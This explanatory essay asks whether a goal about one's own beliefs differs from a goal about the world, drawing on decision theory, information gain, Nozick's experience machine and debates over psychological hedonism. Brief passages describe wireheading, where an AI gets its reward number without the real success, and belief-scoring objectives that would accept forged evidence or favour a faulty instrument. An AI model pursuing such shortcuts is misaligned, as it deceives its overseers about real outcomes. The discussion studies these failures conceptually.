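# Is a goal about one's own beliefs a goal about the world? The experience machine, wireheading and AI objectives over internal states

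## What is the difference between a goal about the world and a goal about one's own beliefs?

A goal about the world succeeds or fails according to how things stand outside its holder's mind, while a goal about one's own beliefs succeeds or fails according to what its holder believes. For example, one doctor might want her patient cured, while another wants to believe that his patient is cured. They would usually act the same way, examining the patient, prescribing a drug and ordering a follow-up test, and a real recovery would give both what they want. But if the laboratory mixed up blood samples and reported a recovery that never happened, the second doctor would still get the belief he wanted, while the first would have failed without knowing it.

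Philosophers know this difference mainly from the debate over whether anything besides experience makes a life go well. It now also matters in practice for AI design, where designers have to write a system's goal as a formula. Some formulas in use score the system's own beliefs, for example by how much uncertainty an experiment removes.

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve goals. An objective is the quantity used to score a system's choices or its training. Its usual mathematical form is a utility function, which assigns a number to each way things could turn out, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A belief state is the probabilities a system assigns to hypotheses at a given moment. The first doctor has a world goal and the second has a belief goal.

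An agent relies on its beliefs to choose every action, even when its goal is about the world. Levine (2026) lays out the standard picture in *Math for AI safety*. The agent cannot see the state of the world, but it receives an observation that carries partial and noisy information about that state. It updates its probabilities and takes the course of action with the highest expected utility according to its own model of the world. In Levine's example, a drone delivering a pizza has a map that mislabels a highway as the destination, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. The drone believes it has delivered the pizza, but its goal has not been met. The goal is a world goal because the utility function takes the pizza's location as its input.

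### Four things a utility function can score

The input can be the state of the world. Levine describes an agent that chooses between two treatments. A hidden variable determines which one works, and the agent's score depends on whether the patient recovers. The score therefore depends on the variable, even though the agent never observes it directly.

The input can instead be the agent's observations. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience that Levine also covers, the goal is a probability distribution over the observations the agent would like to receive. Levine's example is an animal that strongly expects to be at 37°C. A chill counts as a surprise, which the animal removes by dressing warmly. Strictly, though, this function scores the animal's temperature reading rather than its actual temperature, so if its temperature sense got stuck at 37°C, the animal could freeze to death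 while the function still gave the highest score.

A third possibility is to score the belief state itself. The statistician Dennis Lindley began this line of work in 1956, when he used information theory to compare experiments whose only purpose is to gain knowledge. According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, he suggested that if the aim is to learn about some quantity, the natural utility is the information in one's final probability distribution for it. Active inference has a similar term, alongside its preferred observations, that places value on what the agent learns. Levine calls this term "a preference of a second kind".

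Finally, the function can score a reward number. Reinforcement learning, the main technique for training AI agents, gives the system a numerical reward for its actions. A game-playing program, for example, might receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The programmer arranges for the number to follow success, but the training process uses only the number. Researchers call it wireheading when a system obtains the number without the success. Levine cautions that a system trained on a reward often does not pursue that reward once it is in use, so its goal can differ from the objective it was trained on.

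In a good week all four agree. The table gives a doctor's version of each and one way for them to come apart.

| What the function scores | A doctor's version | How it can succeed while the patient stays ill |
|---|---|---|
| State of the world | The infection is gone | It cannot |
| Observations | The blood test reads normal | The laboratory swaps two samples |
| Belief state | The doctor is sure the infection is gone | The doctor misreads an accurate test |
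| Reward number | The hospital pays a bonus for each recovery on file | A clerk enters the wrong code |

### Uncertainty in bits

To score a belief state, a designer needs a number for how uncertain it is. The usual choice is Shannon entropy. For each hypothesis, multiply its probability p by the base-2 logarithm of p, add up the results, and reverse the sign:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A belief split 50/50 between two theories has an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A 90/10 split has 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits, and certainty has zero. The calculation uses only the probabilities, so a 90/10 belief has the same entropy whether the favored theory is true or false.

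Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, define the information gain of an experimental result as the entropy before the result minus the entropy after it. Nobody knows the result when choosing the experiment, so the experimenter averages over the possible results:

expected information gain = H(belief now) − Σ P(result) × H(belief after that result)

The probabilities of the results come from the experimenter's own model. The rule is then to run whichever experiment has the highest expected gain.

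Suppose theories A and B are equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and an instrument points to the correct one 90% of the time. If it points to A, Bayes's rule raises the probability of A to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If it points to B, the probability of B rises to 90% instead. Either result leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the expected gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The expected gain would be 1 bit for a perfect instrument and 0 for one that is right half the time.

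*Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) calculates the same number another way, as the uncertainty about what the instrument will read minus the uncertainty that would remain if one knew the correct theory. Here that is again 1 minus 0.47. This form makes it easier to see that experiments score well when their results are hard to predict even though each theory makes a firm prediction.

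In one run in ten, the instrument points to the false theory, and the system ends up 90% sure of it. The information gain is 0.53 bits, the same as when the instrument points to the true theory.

A single run can make the system more confident in the wrong theory, but on average its beliefs become more accurate. Accuracy here is the probability that the system gives to the true theory, measured on a logarithmic scale. In a good run, this probability rises from 50% to 90%, a gain of 0.85 bits. In a bad run, it falls from 50% to 10%, a loss of 2.32 bits. With nine good runs for every bad one, the average gain is 0.53 bits, the same as the average reduction in entropy. Rainforth and colleagues give a version of the formula that makes this equality general. As long as the system's model is right, it expects an experiment to make its beliefs more accurate by the same amount that it reduces their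 entropy.

The condition matters because the entropy calculation relies on the system's model of the instrument. If the instrument is correct only 60% of the time but the system assumes 90%, the calculation still gives a gain of 0.53 bits, while the log probability the system assigns to the true theory falls by 0.42 bits on average. Rainforth and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, the method works only as well as the model matches the process that generates the data.

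*Optimal experimental design* (2024) notes that the expected information gain is never negative, although a particular result can leave the experimenter less sure than before. Suppose the belief is now 90/10 in favour of A, and a second, independent reading points to B. The belief returns to 50/50 and its entropy rises to one bit. Under the system's current belief, this has an 18% chance of happening. In the other 82% of cases, the second reading agrees with the first and the probability of A rises to nearly 99%. The average gain is 0.21 bits, so a system that scores only information would still take the second reading if there were no penalty for doing so.

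A doctor who only wants the patient cured has no reason to take the second reading. Suppose infections A and B each have a drug that always cures that infection and never the other. Before any test, the chance of a cure is 50%. The first reading raises it to 90%. The second either confirms the choice of drug or leaves the two infections equally likely, so the overall chance of a cure stays at 90%. If the pharmacy stocked only one of the drugs, the first reading would be worthless to her too. The information score is 0.53 bits for the first reading and 0.21 for the second, whatever the pharmacy stocks. Levine makes the general point that an ordinary utility maximiser values information only as a means, while an agent with an information term values it directly. The two goals can therefore recommend different actions even when no instrument has failed and nobody has been deceived.

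The second doctor wants to hold a particular belief, that his patient is cured. Information gain measures only the reduction in uncertainty, whichever belief results. The beliefs of a doctor sure that his patient will recover have the same entropy as those of a doctor sure that his patient will die.

### A predictor without goals

The distinction matters for a current proposal for safer AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system called the Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without having goals of its own. They define a goal-directed agent as one that breaks a prior symmetry by "preferring one environmental outcome to another", all else being equal. A chess program qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. So does a classifier that artificially gives double weight to one class, but not one trained simply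 to fit its probabilities to the data. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) keep the same definition in *The Scientist AI*, and *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from LawZero, the nonprofit developing the system, promises predictions "without pursuing goals of its own". Yet the 2025 proposal also includes a component that favours the experiments expected to sharpen the system's beliefs most. That component ranks an expected gain of 0.53 bits above one of 0.21, which is a preference of some kind, but it treats theory A and theory B alike, which is the sort of symmetry the definition asks for. Whether it prefers one outcome *in the environment* to another depends on whether a goal about beliefs is, or turns into, a goal about the world.

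### Three tests

A goal's satisfaction condition is whatever has to be true for the goal to succeed. We can find it by varying the fact while holding the belief fixed, then doing the reverse, and seeing which change affects the score. The first doctor's score changes with the infection, while an entropy score changes with the probabilities and stays the same if only the truth changes.

**What must the system change to satisfy it?** This test can give a different answer from the first. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) credits the robot Adam as the first machine to make novel scientific discoveries through cycles of hypothesis and experiment. Adam studied yeast genetics. It chose experiments that would discriminate among competing hypotheses, carried them out with laboratory robotics, and revised the probabilities of the hypotheses in light of the results. The revision took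 place inside a computer but depended on physical experiments. So a belief goal can require a system to act on the world even if the condition that satisfies the goal lies wholly within the system, and physical activity alone cannot show that a system has a world goal.

The two kinds of goal may produce much the same behaviour when the only way to a confident belief is through a working instrument. They are easier to tell apart when there is a shortcut to the belief. Suppose one doctor wants her patient cured, another wants to believe that his patient is cured, and a colleague offers each of them a forged test result and a reliable way to forget the forgery. The first doctor has no reason to accept, since she can see now that her patient would stay ill, but the second has no reason to refuse unless he also wants something else. The same test applies to a machine, except that a system that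 passes up the shortcut may simply have no representation of it, in which case its restraint is no evidence about its goal.

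## What does the experience machine show about caring only for mental states?

The offer of a forged result and a way to forget it is a small version of a thought experiment that philosophers have debated since Robert Nozick (1974) proposed it in *The Experience Machine*. Nozick imagined a tank in which neuropsychologists stimulate a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. While inside, she does not know she is in a tank. She plugs in for life, but comes out briefly every two years to choose her next experiences from a large library. Nozick also removed some practical reasons for saying no. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside, and a few moments of distress beforehand count for little against a lifetime of bliss. He then asked readers whether they would plug in.

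Nozick expected them to refuse, and he suggested three reasons. People want to do things as well as have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and Nozick thought that someone who has spent years in a tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly. Finally, many want contact with something deeper than a reality that other people made, which is all the tank offers.

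Nozick then imagined further machines to fix these defects. A transformation machine could make someone brave before she entered the tank, and a result machine could produce in the world any result she would have produced herself. Nozick still objected, because the machines would be living people's lives for them. But the first doctor, who only wants her patient cured, would not object to a result machine that cured him. Nozick's ideal of living one's own life in contact with reality therefore requires more than a world goal does.

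In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick dropped the two-year breaks. Friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, the user forgets having chosen to enter, and an optional random device can add uncertainty to the program. He also gave an example without a machine. Few parents would wish their child a happy life that rested on deceptions the child never discovered, with friends who only pretended to admire his work, a partner who had secret affairs and children who detested him. The deceived man enjoys his work and family because he thinks they are as they seem, but, Nozick wrote, "he wants them to be so".

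### The theories under attack

Nozick argued against mental-state theories of well-being, which hold that only how a life feels from the inside makes it good or bad for the person living it. The best-known example is hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain count. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, sets out the argument in two premises: plugging in would not be best for a person, and hedonism entails that it would be. The conclusion is that hedonism is false.

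Critics before Nozick mostly objected that hedonists valued the wrong mental states. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, gives the example of Sigmund Freud, who refused painkillers during his final illness because they dulled his thinking. Someone who thinks Freud chose well may conclude that clear thought can be worth more than comfort, but thinking also goes on in the mind. Nozick's objection applies to every mental-state theory, because the machine can supply any experience a theory counts as valuable.

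Outside events can still matter on these theories by causing mental states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives the example of a Nobel Prize, which on a mental-state theory improves the winner's life only through effects such as pleasure. A prize that she never heard about, and that changed nothing else in her experience, would not improve her life.

The encyclopedia also describes a subjective variant of the desire theory of well-being that comes close to a belief goal. On the standard theory, a life goes better when its owner gets what she wants. On the subjective variant, it goes better when she *believes* that she is getting what she wants. The first doctor wants her patient cured, and when the laboratory swaps the blood samples, she receives a false report of a cure. The report does nothing to satisfy her desire on the standard theory, but on the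 subjective variant it does her as much good as a real cure for as long as she believes it.

The variant still differs from a belief goal in one respect. The first doctor's desire is about the patient, even though the theory measures her success by her belief. The second doctor wants the belief itself, so the two desire theories agree about him, since he gets what he wants just by having the belief. The encyclopedia makes the general point that when a person's desires concern only mental states, the standard desire theory can't be distinguished from a mental-state theory.

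### What people choose

Nozick guessed how people would answer. On August 15, 2012, Dan Weijers surveyed students in four first-year university classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one of seven scenarios. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) reports that 66 of the 79 students who read Nozick's 1974 version, or 84%, preferred reality.

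Some of those who refused gave reasons that had little to do with the value of reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of them did not accept the terms of the story, for example because they worried that the machine would malfunction. Another 9% said that coming out every two years would be depressing. Without the 34%, there would still be about 44 refusals and 13 acceptances, so failure to accept the story's terms does not explain why the majority refused.

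Status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, could explain more of it. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates the bias with an experiment in which students randomly received either a mug or a chocolate bar. Only about 10% accepted a free swap. Random assignment would have given about half of them the gift they liked less, so most of those students apparently came to prefer what they already had.

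Felipe De Brigard tested this explanation in 2010 by reversing Nozick's story. As The Chronicle of Higher Education reported, he asked undergraduates to imagine a stranger telling them that their whole life so far had been a computer program, and asked whether they would like to unplug. When the story gave no details of their real life, 54% chose reality. The figure was 13% when real life meant a maximum-security prison and 50% when it meant life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. In another version, which stressed that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, 59% preferred to stay in the machine, by Weijers's account.

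Later accounts do not always distinguish these versions. The encyclopedia gives 13% as the share who chose reality when they imagined being already connected, without mentioning the prison. That figure comes from three students out of 24, and both a hedonist and someone who values reality might hesitate to swap an ordinary life for a prison cell. The other versions are better evidence, since about half the students were willing to stay in a simulation even when the alternative was a life in Monaco. But De Brigard never gave his students Nozick's original story, so any comparison with the 84% is between two different groups.

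Basil Smith argued in 2011 for a more sympathetic explanation, that people who decline to leave the machine may be holding on to particular things they value, such as their friends and their home. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, tested part of this idea on American online workers. Of 140 people offered a private machine, 42% said that accepting would be best for them. Another 101 read the same offer but were also told that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would be out of contact whatever the participant decided. In this group, 68% accepted.

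Weijers concluded that people matter more to us than reality does. But a person who stays outside because her husband is there wants to be with *him*, which is a goal about the world. Once he has gone into a tank, she loses that reason to stay, and we would expect her to change her mind if the real husband had mattered to her all along. The 68% does suggest that few people want contact with reality in the abstract strongly enough to give up a more enjoyable life for it.

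Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven changed the technology instead. In their 2018 study, which the encyclopedia summarises, 29% of participants accepted a short version of the machine, while 53% accepted a pill. Some of the difference may be because pills are more familiar than electrodes. The pill also changes how people feel while leaving them able to see the world around them, so they lose much less contact with reality. Someone who cared a great deal about that contact could reasonably refuse the machine and take the pill.

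Weijers designed a version of the thought experiment to reduce status quo bias. In it, a stranger named Boris has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine without noticing the switches, and nearly all his best experiences came from the machine. He must now choose one for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. About 55% of respondents said the machine would be best for him.

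That is about 40 percentage points more than the 16% who accepted Nozick's original offer, but Weijers changed several things at once. Weijers later attributed 16 points of the difference to cleaning up the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to splitting the stranger's past equally between the machine and reality, which was the only change aimed directly at status quo bias.

Rowland (2017) also points out, in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, that Boris's life in the machine would be far more enjoyable than his life outside. So someone could believe that contact with reality is good for him and still recommend the machine, because she thinks the extra pleasure outweighs it. The 55% may therefore include many people who reject hedonism. De Brigard's results give this reading some support, since far more students chose reality when it meant living in Monaco than when it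 meant prison.

Philosophers do not seem to be much better judges of these cases. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr reports evidence against the idea that training protects them from bias. According to the encyclopedia's summary of that 2018 study, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality misread the story, compared with 39% of the other people who chose it. Philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions of the story.

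Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, ran a series of studies on how laypeople judge who is "happy", "doing well" or living a "good life", and found that these judgements depended far more on psychological conditions than on external ones. This is in tension with the old assumption that almost everyone rejects mental-state theories. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes the reluctance to plug in to status quo bias and risk aversion. The surveys give him good reason to doubt that the 84% measures a love of reality. They give much weaker support to the claim that most people care only about their experiences, since in nearly every version a large minority chose a real life that promised them less pleasure.

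### Two lives that feel the same

Several philosophers have tried to avoid these problems by comparing lives that are equally pleasant. In Roger Crisp's version, one person writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and lives with courage and love, while a second has exactly the same experiences inside a machine. Shelly Kagan compares two lives in which a businessman dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In one life he is right, and in the other they all deceived him for their own gain. Eden Lin argues for such comparisons because the two lives differ only in their relation to reality, and because readers don't have to imagine plugging themselves into a machine.

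A mental-state theory implies that the two lives in each pair are equally good for the people living them. Many readers feel the real one is better. To test this feeling, Rowland gave 81 online workers a new version of the Boris story, in which Boris would be equally happy and live equally long either way. Seventy-three (90%) said he should choose the real life.

But the form offered only two answers, so a convinced hedonist could not say that the lives were equally good. Rowland replies that respondents also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Most wrote that reality mattered in itself. Rowland adds that people who saw no difference would have split about evenly between the two answers.

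The explanations are decent evidence, but the point about an even split is weaker because of what the encyclopedia calls the freebie problem. Someone who is 95% sure that only experience counts, and leaves a 5% chance that reality adds something, should pick the real life every time because she gives up nothing by doing so. Eighty-one people like her would have voted 81 to 0 for reality, even though each was nearly certain that hedonism is true. Nozick's original question had the advantage that people had to give up pleasure to keep reality, so their refusal was a sign of how much they valued it.

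Bramble has a different doubt about the comparison. He finds it much easier to believe that two lives with identical experiences are equally good than that plugging in halfway through an ordinary life would be best for someone. He therefore finds the tidier version of the argument, which compares the two lives, less persuasive.

### How hedonists reply

Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, accepts that we care about more than our experiences but denies that this refutes hedonism. He argues that the experience machine argument uses "matters" in two senses. Something can matter to me in the sense that I want it, such as rain today, or in the sense that my life goes better for having it. Nozick's story shows that reality matters to people in the first sense, but hedonism is a theory about the second.

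Silverstein imagines a world in which tobacco companies have made cigarettes so addictive that nearly everyone wants to smoke for its own sake. Smoking brings these people no enjoyment, and they refuse a cure that would free them to pursue their happiness. It is hard to believe that satisfying this desire does them any good. Silverstein concludes that even a nearly universal desire is fallible evidence of what is good for people.

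He also offers an explanation of how people came to want contact with reality. Desires that have led to happiness grow stronger, and in time people pursue what they desire for its own sake. A student may take up philosophy because she enjoys it and later want to do it even when she doesn't. On this account, people want to stay connected to reality because doing so has usually made them happy. Crisp gives an evolutionary explanation, in which early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive and those who valued real accomplishment became better hunters.

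Bramble is not satisfied with either story, because both explain why a person might want reality for herself but not how that desire would lead her to think reality is good for people in general. He also asks which judgements about well-being we could still trust if having a history of this kind discredits an intuition. A hedonist who dismisses our intuitions about reality on these grounds needs to show that the intuition in favour of pleasure has no such history.

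Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply to the comparison of lives that feel identical from the inside. In Crisp's example, the first person leaves the world a novel and some discoveries, while the second leaves it nothing. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that we may prefer the first life because it did more good for others, and then mistake this preference for a judgement about what was good for the person who lived it. Their reply is persuasive about the novelist, but it is weaker against Kagan's businessman if he does the same work and supports the same family in both versions.

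### Indifference without a survey

None of these disputes affects a simpler argument that the identical lives also provide. It applies to anything that ranks lives or outcomes. If the ranking depends only on inner states, it has the form

value of a life = f(inner states in that life)

where f is any rule that turns those states into a number. Two lives with the same inner states give f the same input, so they get the same value. The rule might reward pleasure, calm, certainty or a belief that the patient has recovered. This is why no bias in a survey can touch the argument. Surveys help to find out whether *people* rank lives in this way. If someone sincerely prefers the honest version of the businessman's life, and not just because of its effects on others, then her ranking depends on something besides his inner states.

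A hedonist can avoid the indifference by letting facts outside the mind affect well-being. Fred Feldman's truth-adjusted hedonism, which Bramble discusses, gives more weight to pleasure in something true than to equal pleasure in something false, so the businessman who is right about his family has the better life. But then two people can feel exactly the same and differ in well-being, so well-being no longer depends on inner states alone.

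The same reasoning holds for an artificial system, whether or not it has experiences. The system from the earlier example is undecided between theories A and B and believes its instrument is 90% reliable. It could be in a laboratory where the instrument works and A is true, or in one where B is true but the instrument has jammed and always reports A. If it gets the same reading in both and does not know about the fault, it ends up with the same probabilities and the same score.

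This indifference covers only differences that leave no trace in the system's beliefs. If the instrument stayed jammed for hundreds of readings, the system might notice that the occasional errors it expected had stopped. Its beliefs in the two laboratories would then diverge, and so could its scores. Similarly, Nozick's users have to forget that they entered the machine, because the memory would spoil their pleasure.

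A formula that scores only inner states gives no weight to whether an instrument works, so it doesn't favor a jammed instrument for being jammed. But exact ties between a working instrument and a jammed one are rare, and any small difference in inner state breaks the tie. If one laboratory leaves the system in a state worth 0.54 bits and the other in a state worth 0.53, the formula ranks the first higher, whichever laboratory has the working instrument. A person who values both pleasure and reality might turn down a great deal of pleasure to stay outside the tank. Under the formula, even the smallest inner gain is enough to decide the ranking, because reality has no weight against it.

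Nozick also held that contact with reality is good for us, and in 1989 he added that it is important whether or not we desire it. Bramble agrees that someone who would gladly plug in seems to be making a mistake about her own good. This claim about value does not carry over to a machine's objective. A designer can leave contact with reality out of that objective even if it is essential to a good human life. Conversely, if hedonism were true of people, a system scored on whether patients recover would still have a world goal.

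For the same reason, we can't use polls about the tank to predict what AI systems would choose. The 84% refusal rate reflects the desires of students who already had lives, friends and plans outside the machine. A system scored only on its uncertainty need not have any comparable desire. Silverstein's distinction is useful here because his defence of hedonism leaves open what a person or system is trying to achieve, which is the question for a designer.

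### Pleasure, certainty and knowledge

The comparison between the tank and a belief goal is weaker than it first seems. Nozick's machine offers pleasant experiences, and the pleasure someone feels in the tank is real. The machine can also provide real certainty, since a person can be completely sure of something false. It can even give the second doctor what he wants, by showing him a recovered patient and making him forget the tank.

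The experience machine cannot provide knowledge of what is happening outside it. Hawkins says that she would refuse to enter because she would no longer know what became of the people she loves. Being told that they would be fine would not comfort her much, because part of loving them is wanting to follow their lives. She is fairly sure that she would still want to know even if knowing were bad for her. Knowledge is partly a state of mind, but someone who wants it for its own sake, and not just to feel informed, has a reason to stay out of the machine.

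True belief falls somewhere between the two. Suppose the tank shows a doctor that her patient has recovered, and by coincidence the patient outside really has. Her belief is true, but the program would have shown her the same scene if he had died. Nozick thought that this kind of luck was not enough. What he valued was the connection to reality, and on his account of knowledge a belief has to track the facts. (Whether her belief in the tank is about the real patient at all depends on what gives beliefs their content.)

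Whether the indifference argument applies to an objective "over beliefs" therefore depends on the formula. It applies to an entropy score, which is calculated only from the system's probabilities, but not to an accuracy score, which also depends on which theory is true.

Information gain also differs from pleasure in that it requires uncertainty. A tank could satisfy a hedonist by keeping her in the same bliss for years, but a seeker of information who became certain of everything would have nothing to gain from another observation. The tank would have to keep giving the seeker new questions, which Nozick's optional random device could help with, and then answers that she found convincing, whether or not they were true.

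## Can wanting a state of mind do the work of wanting something in the world?

Outside the tank, people have to get their pleasures by dealing with the world. A mother who wanted only to feel good might still feed her children, because seeing them hungry made her miserable. Psychological hedonism is the claim that everybody is like her and ultimately wants only pleasure and freedom from pain. It is a theory of what people want, unlike the hedonism Nozick attacked, which is a theory of what is good for them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, it is one version of the view that all motives are self-interested, which has had few major defenders besides Thomas Hobbes and Jeremy Bentham. Most philosophers reject it, but the long argument over it has produced a detailed account of how an agent with purely inner goals would behave.

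The claim depends on the word "ultimately". Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, describes practical reasoning as a process in which a desire and a belief together produce another desire. Someone who wants to be rid of a headache and believes that aspirin will cure it comes to want aspirin and, if she believes the corner shop sells it, to go there. Desires produced in this way are instrumental, and all others are ultimate. A hedonist can therefore accept that parents want healthy children, as long as they want them only as a means to feeling good. The doctor who wants to believe that his patient is cured also wants to prescribe the right drug, but only as a means to that belief.

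### Butler's stone

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, published the classic argument against this view in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726). He distinguished self-love, a general desire for one's own happiness, from desires for particular things outside oneself, such as food, honour or the good of a friend. Eating is more enjoyable than swallowing a stone, he argued, because people have an appetite for food and none for stones, so the pleasure depends on a desire for something other than pleasure. He also argued that a person with only self-love could not be happy, because happiness consists in getting the particular things one wants.

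Some pleasures do not fit this account. Warm sunshine can please someone who was not wanting it. But Butler's point holds for much of what people enjoy. A parent whose child recovers, for example, would feel no relief if she had not wanted the recovery.

The philosopher Elliott Sober replied in 1992 that this leaves the main question open. Even if pleasure in eating requires a desire for food, a desire for pleasure might have caused the desire for food. Hedonists accept that people want external things and offer an explanation of why, and Butler's argument does not show that their explanation is wrong.

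Butler's account of kindness also fits the two doctors. He wrote that love of one's neighbour, considered as a virtue, is satisfied by the awareness of trying to do good, but as a natural affection it is satisfied only by "the actual accomplishment" of the good. A doctor with this affection fails if her patient dies, however hard she tried and however sure she is that she did her best.

### Two ways to build a parent

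In their 1998 book *Unto Others*, Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson asked which kind of motive natural selection was more likely to produce, using parental care as their test case. Biologists also use the word "altruism" for behaviour that lowers an animal's own reproductive success and raises another's, whatever the motive. In *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, Doris, Stich and colleagues (2025) trace part of the disagreement over altruism to differences in how people use the word. Parental care avoids this problem because it usually spreads the parent's own genes. There is then no sacrifice for evolution to explain, and the open question is what the parent wants.

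Sober and Wilson compared two designs for a parent's motivation. A direct parent wants her child to do well for its own sake. An indirect parent wants only to feel good, but she feels good when her child does well and bad when it does badly.

They began with availability, since natural selection can spread a trait only if some ancestors already had it. Both designs use beliefs and desires, so a population that could produce one could probably produce the other. They also found no clear difference in how much energy the designs use. Garson (2016) explains in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* that there is no reason to think it takes more effort to represent "you eat ice cream" than "I eat ice cream".

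The remaining consideration was reliability. Parents who neglect their children risk having no grandchildren, so selection should favour whichever design gets the children looked after more often. Both kinds of parent have to notice that the child needs help, but the indirect parent also has to feel bad about it, and that extra step can fail.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each parent notices a need 90% of the time and that the indirect parent's feelings follow her belief 95% of the time. If everything else works perfectly, the direct parent acts in 90% of cases and the indirect parent in 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%. The indirect parent's child goes without help 14.5% of the time instead of 10%. The indirect parent would have to notice nearly 95% of needs to help as often as the direct parent.

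The feeling must also be strong enough. Sober and Wilson point out that unless the indirect parent gets more pleasure from seeing her children do well than from chocolate ice cream or a massage, she will sometimes choose the ice cream. They add that a parent with both kinds of motive would be more reliable than one with only the indirect kind. If each motive independently leads the parent with both to act in 95% of the cases she notices, at least one will do so in 99.75% of them. She then helps in 89.8% of all cases, including those she doesn't notice.

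Stich finds these arguments weak. Fear also works through a feeling. People could have evolved an ultimate desire to take protective action whenever they believed they were in danger, which would have required one fewer link between belief and action, but they evolved fear instead. Their fear of a tiger also evolved to be much stronger than their fear of a stubbed toe. Backup systems have drawbacks, and evolution does not always supply them, as the lack of a second heart in humans shows.

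Stich also reports an objection from the philosopher Edouard Machery. A direct parent has many other ultimate desires, so her concern for the child has to outweigh them. If it does so only 95% of the time, she too acts in 85.5% of cases and loses her advantage. Multiplying probabilities shows that an extra link is a disadvantage when the two designs are otherwise equally good, but it can't show that they are.

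Not every inner goal depends on this link, either. Stich describes one indirect parent who already feels bad and believes that helping will stop the feeling, and another who expects to feel bad later if she doesn't help now. The second parent doesn't have to be distressed now, so the 95% figure does not apply to her, but she must keep believing that neglect would make her feel bad.

### A pill for the worry

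The numbers so far have left out any other way to feel better. Suppose a pill could remove the indirect parent's worry without helping the child. Let the worry be W units. Helping removes all of it and costs 3 units of effort, while the pill costs 1 unit and works with probability q. The indirect parent compares

helping: W − 3  
pill: qW − 1

and she helps only if (1 − q)W is greater than 2.

If her worry is 10 units, she helps as long as the pill works less than 80% of the time. If the pill works 90% of the time, she helps only when her worry exceeds 20 units and takes the pill for smaller troubles. So far she looks like a sensible parent who saves her effort for serious needs. But if the pill always works, (1 − q)W is zero and no amount of worry will make her help. The direct parent might also take the pill to steady her nerves on the way to the hospital, but she would still go.

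So the indirect parent's behaviour can change completely when a better pill becomes available, even though her child, her feelings and her goal are the same. The 4.5 percentage points lost because the feeling is unreliable are small by comparison.

Neuroscientists have given rats something like this pill. In the helping behaviour test, a rat finds a cagemate trapped in a container that opens only from the outside, and learns over repeated sessions to open the door. *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues, 2016) found that rats given midazolam, an anti-anxiety drug, helped less. This suggests that some kind of emotional response helps drive the rescue.

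The drug result doesn't show that the rats wanted relief. They did not choose the drug, and a rat that wanted its cagemate free might also need some alarm before it acted. The trapped rat's distress doesn't fully explain the door-opening either. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, 33 of 47 rats became regular door-openers when the trapped rat belonged to a familiar strain, but only 5 of 24 did so for an unfamiliar strain, even though alarm calls did not differ between the two conditions.

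### A belief that evidence cannot shift

Stich takes Sober and Wilson's argument about what the indirect parent learns from experience much more seriously than their others. This parent helps because she expects to feel better. If she helps several times and feels no better, she may stop expecting it and stop helping, unless she is under what Sober and Wilson call an "unalterable illusion". Stich adds that the parent might instead conclude that she had chosen the wrong way to help. Still, her care depends on an ordinary belief about her own feelings, which evidence, bad reasoning or an odd theory could overturn. Losing that belief would end her care altogether, while her child would lose only some help if the feeling sometimes failed to appear.

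He replies that natural selection might have supplied the illusion. Minds seem to contain belief-like states that guide reasoning but that evidence can hardly dislodge. Stich calls them sub-doxastic states, meaning that they lie below the level of ordinary belief. One example is the grammatical rules that many linguists think underlie speech. A speaker can have quite mistaken opinions about these rules and still follow them when speaking. Another example comes from the psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke, who propose that children are born with assumptions about physical objects. These assumptions still affect adults' performance in experiments after they have learned better theories.

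If the expectation that helping brings relief were equally resistant to change, the indirect parent would keep her desire to help, and selection would not favor the direct parent as more reliable. Stich concludes only that the evolutionary argument fails to rule out that parents are like this.

Armin Schulz defended Sober and Wilson's argument in a 2011 reassessment. Garson cites him in support of a modest reading, which treats the argument as one piece of evidence for altruism alongside findings from neuroscience and social psychology. Garson also denies that Stich has made the indirect parent fully as reliable as the direct one. The indirect parent still needs a desire for pleasure, a stubborn belief and a resulting desire to help, while the direct parent needs only the desire to help. A mutation could prevent the stubborn belief from developing, and even a very small difference in reliability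 can have large effects over evolutionary time.

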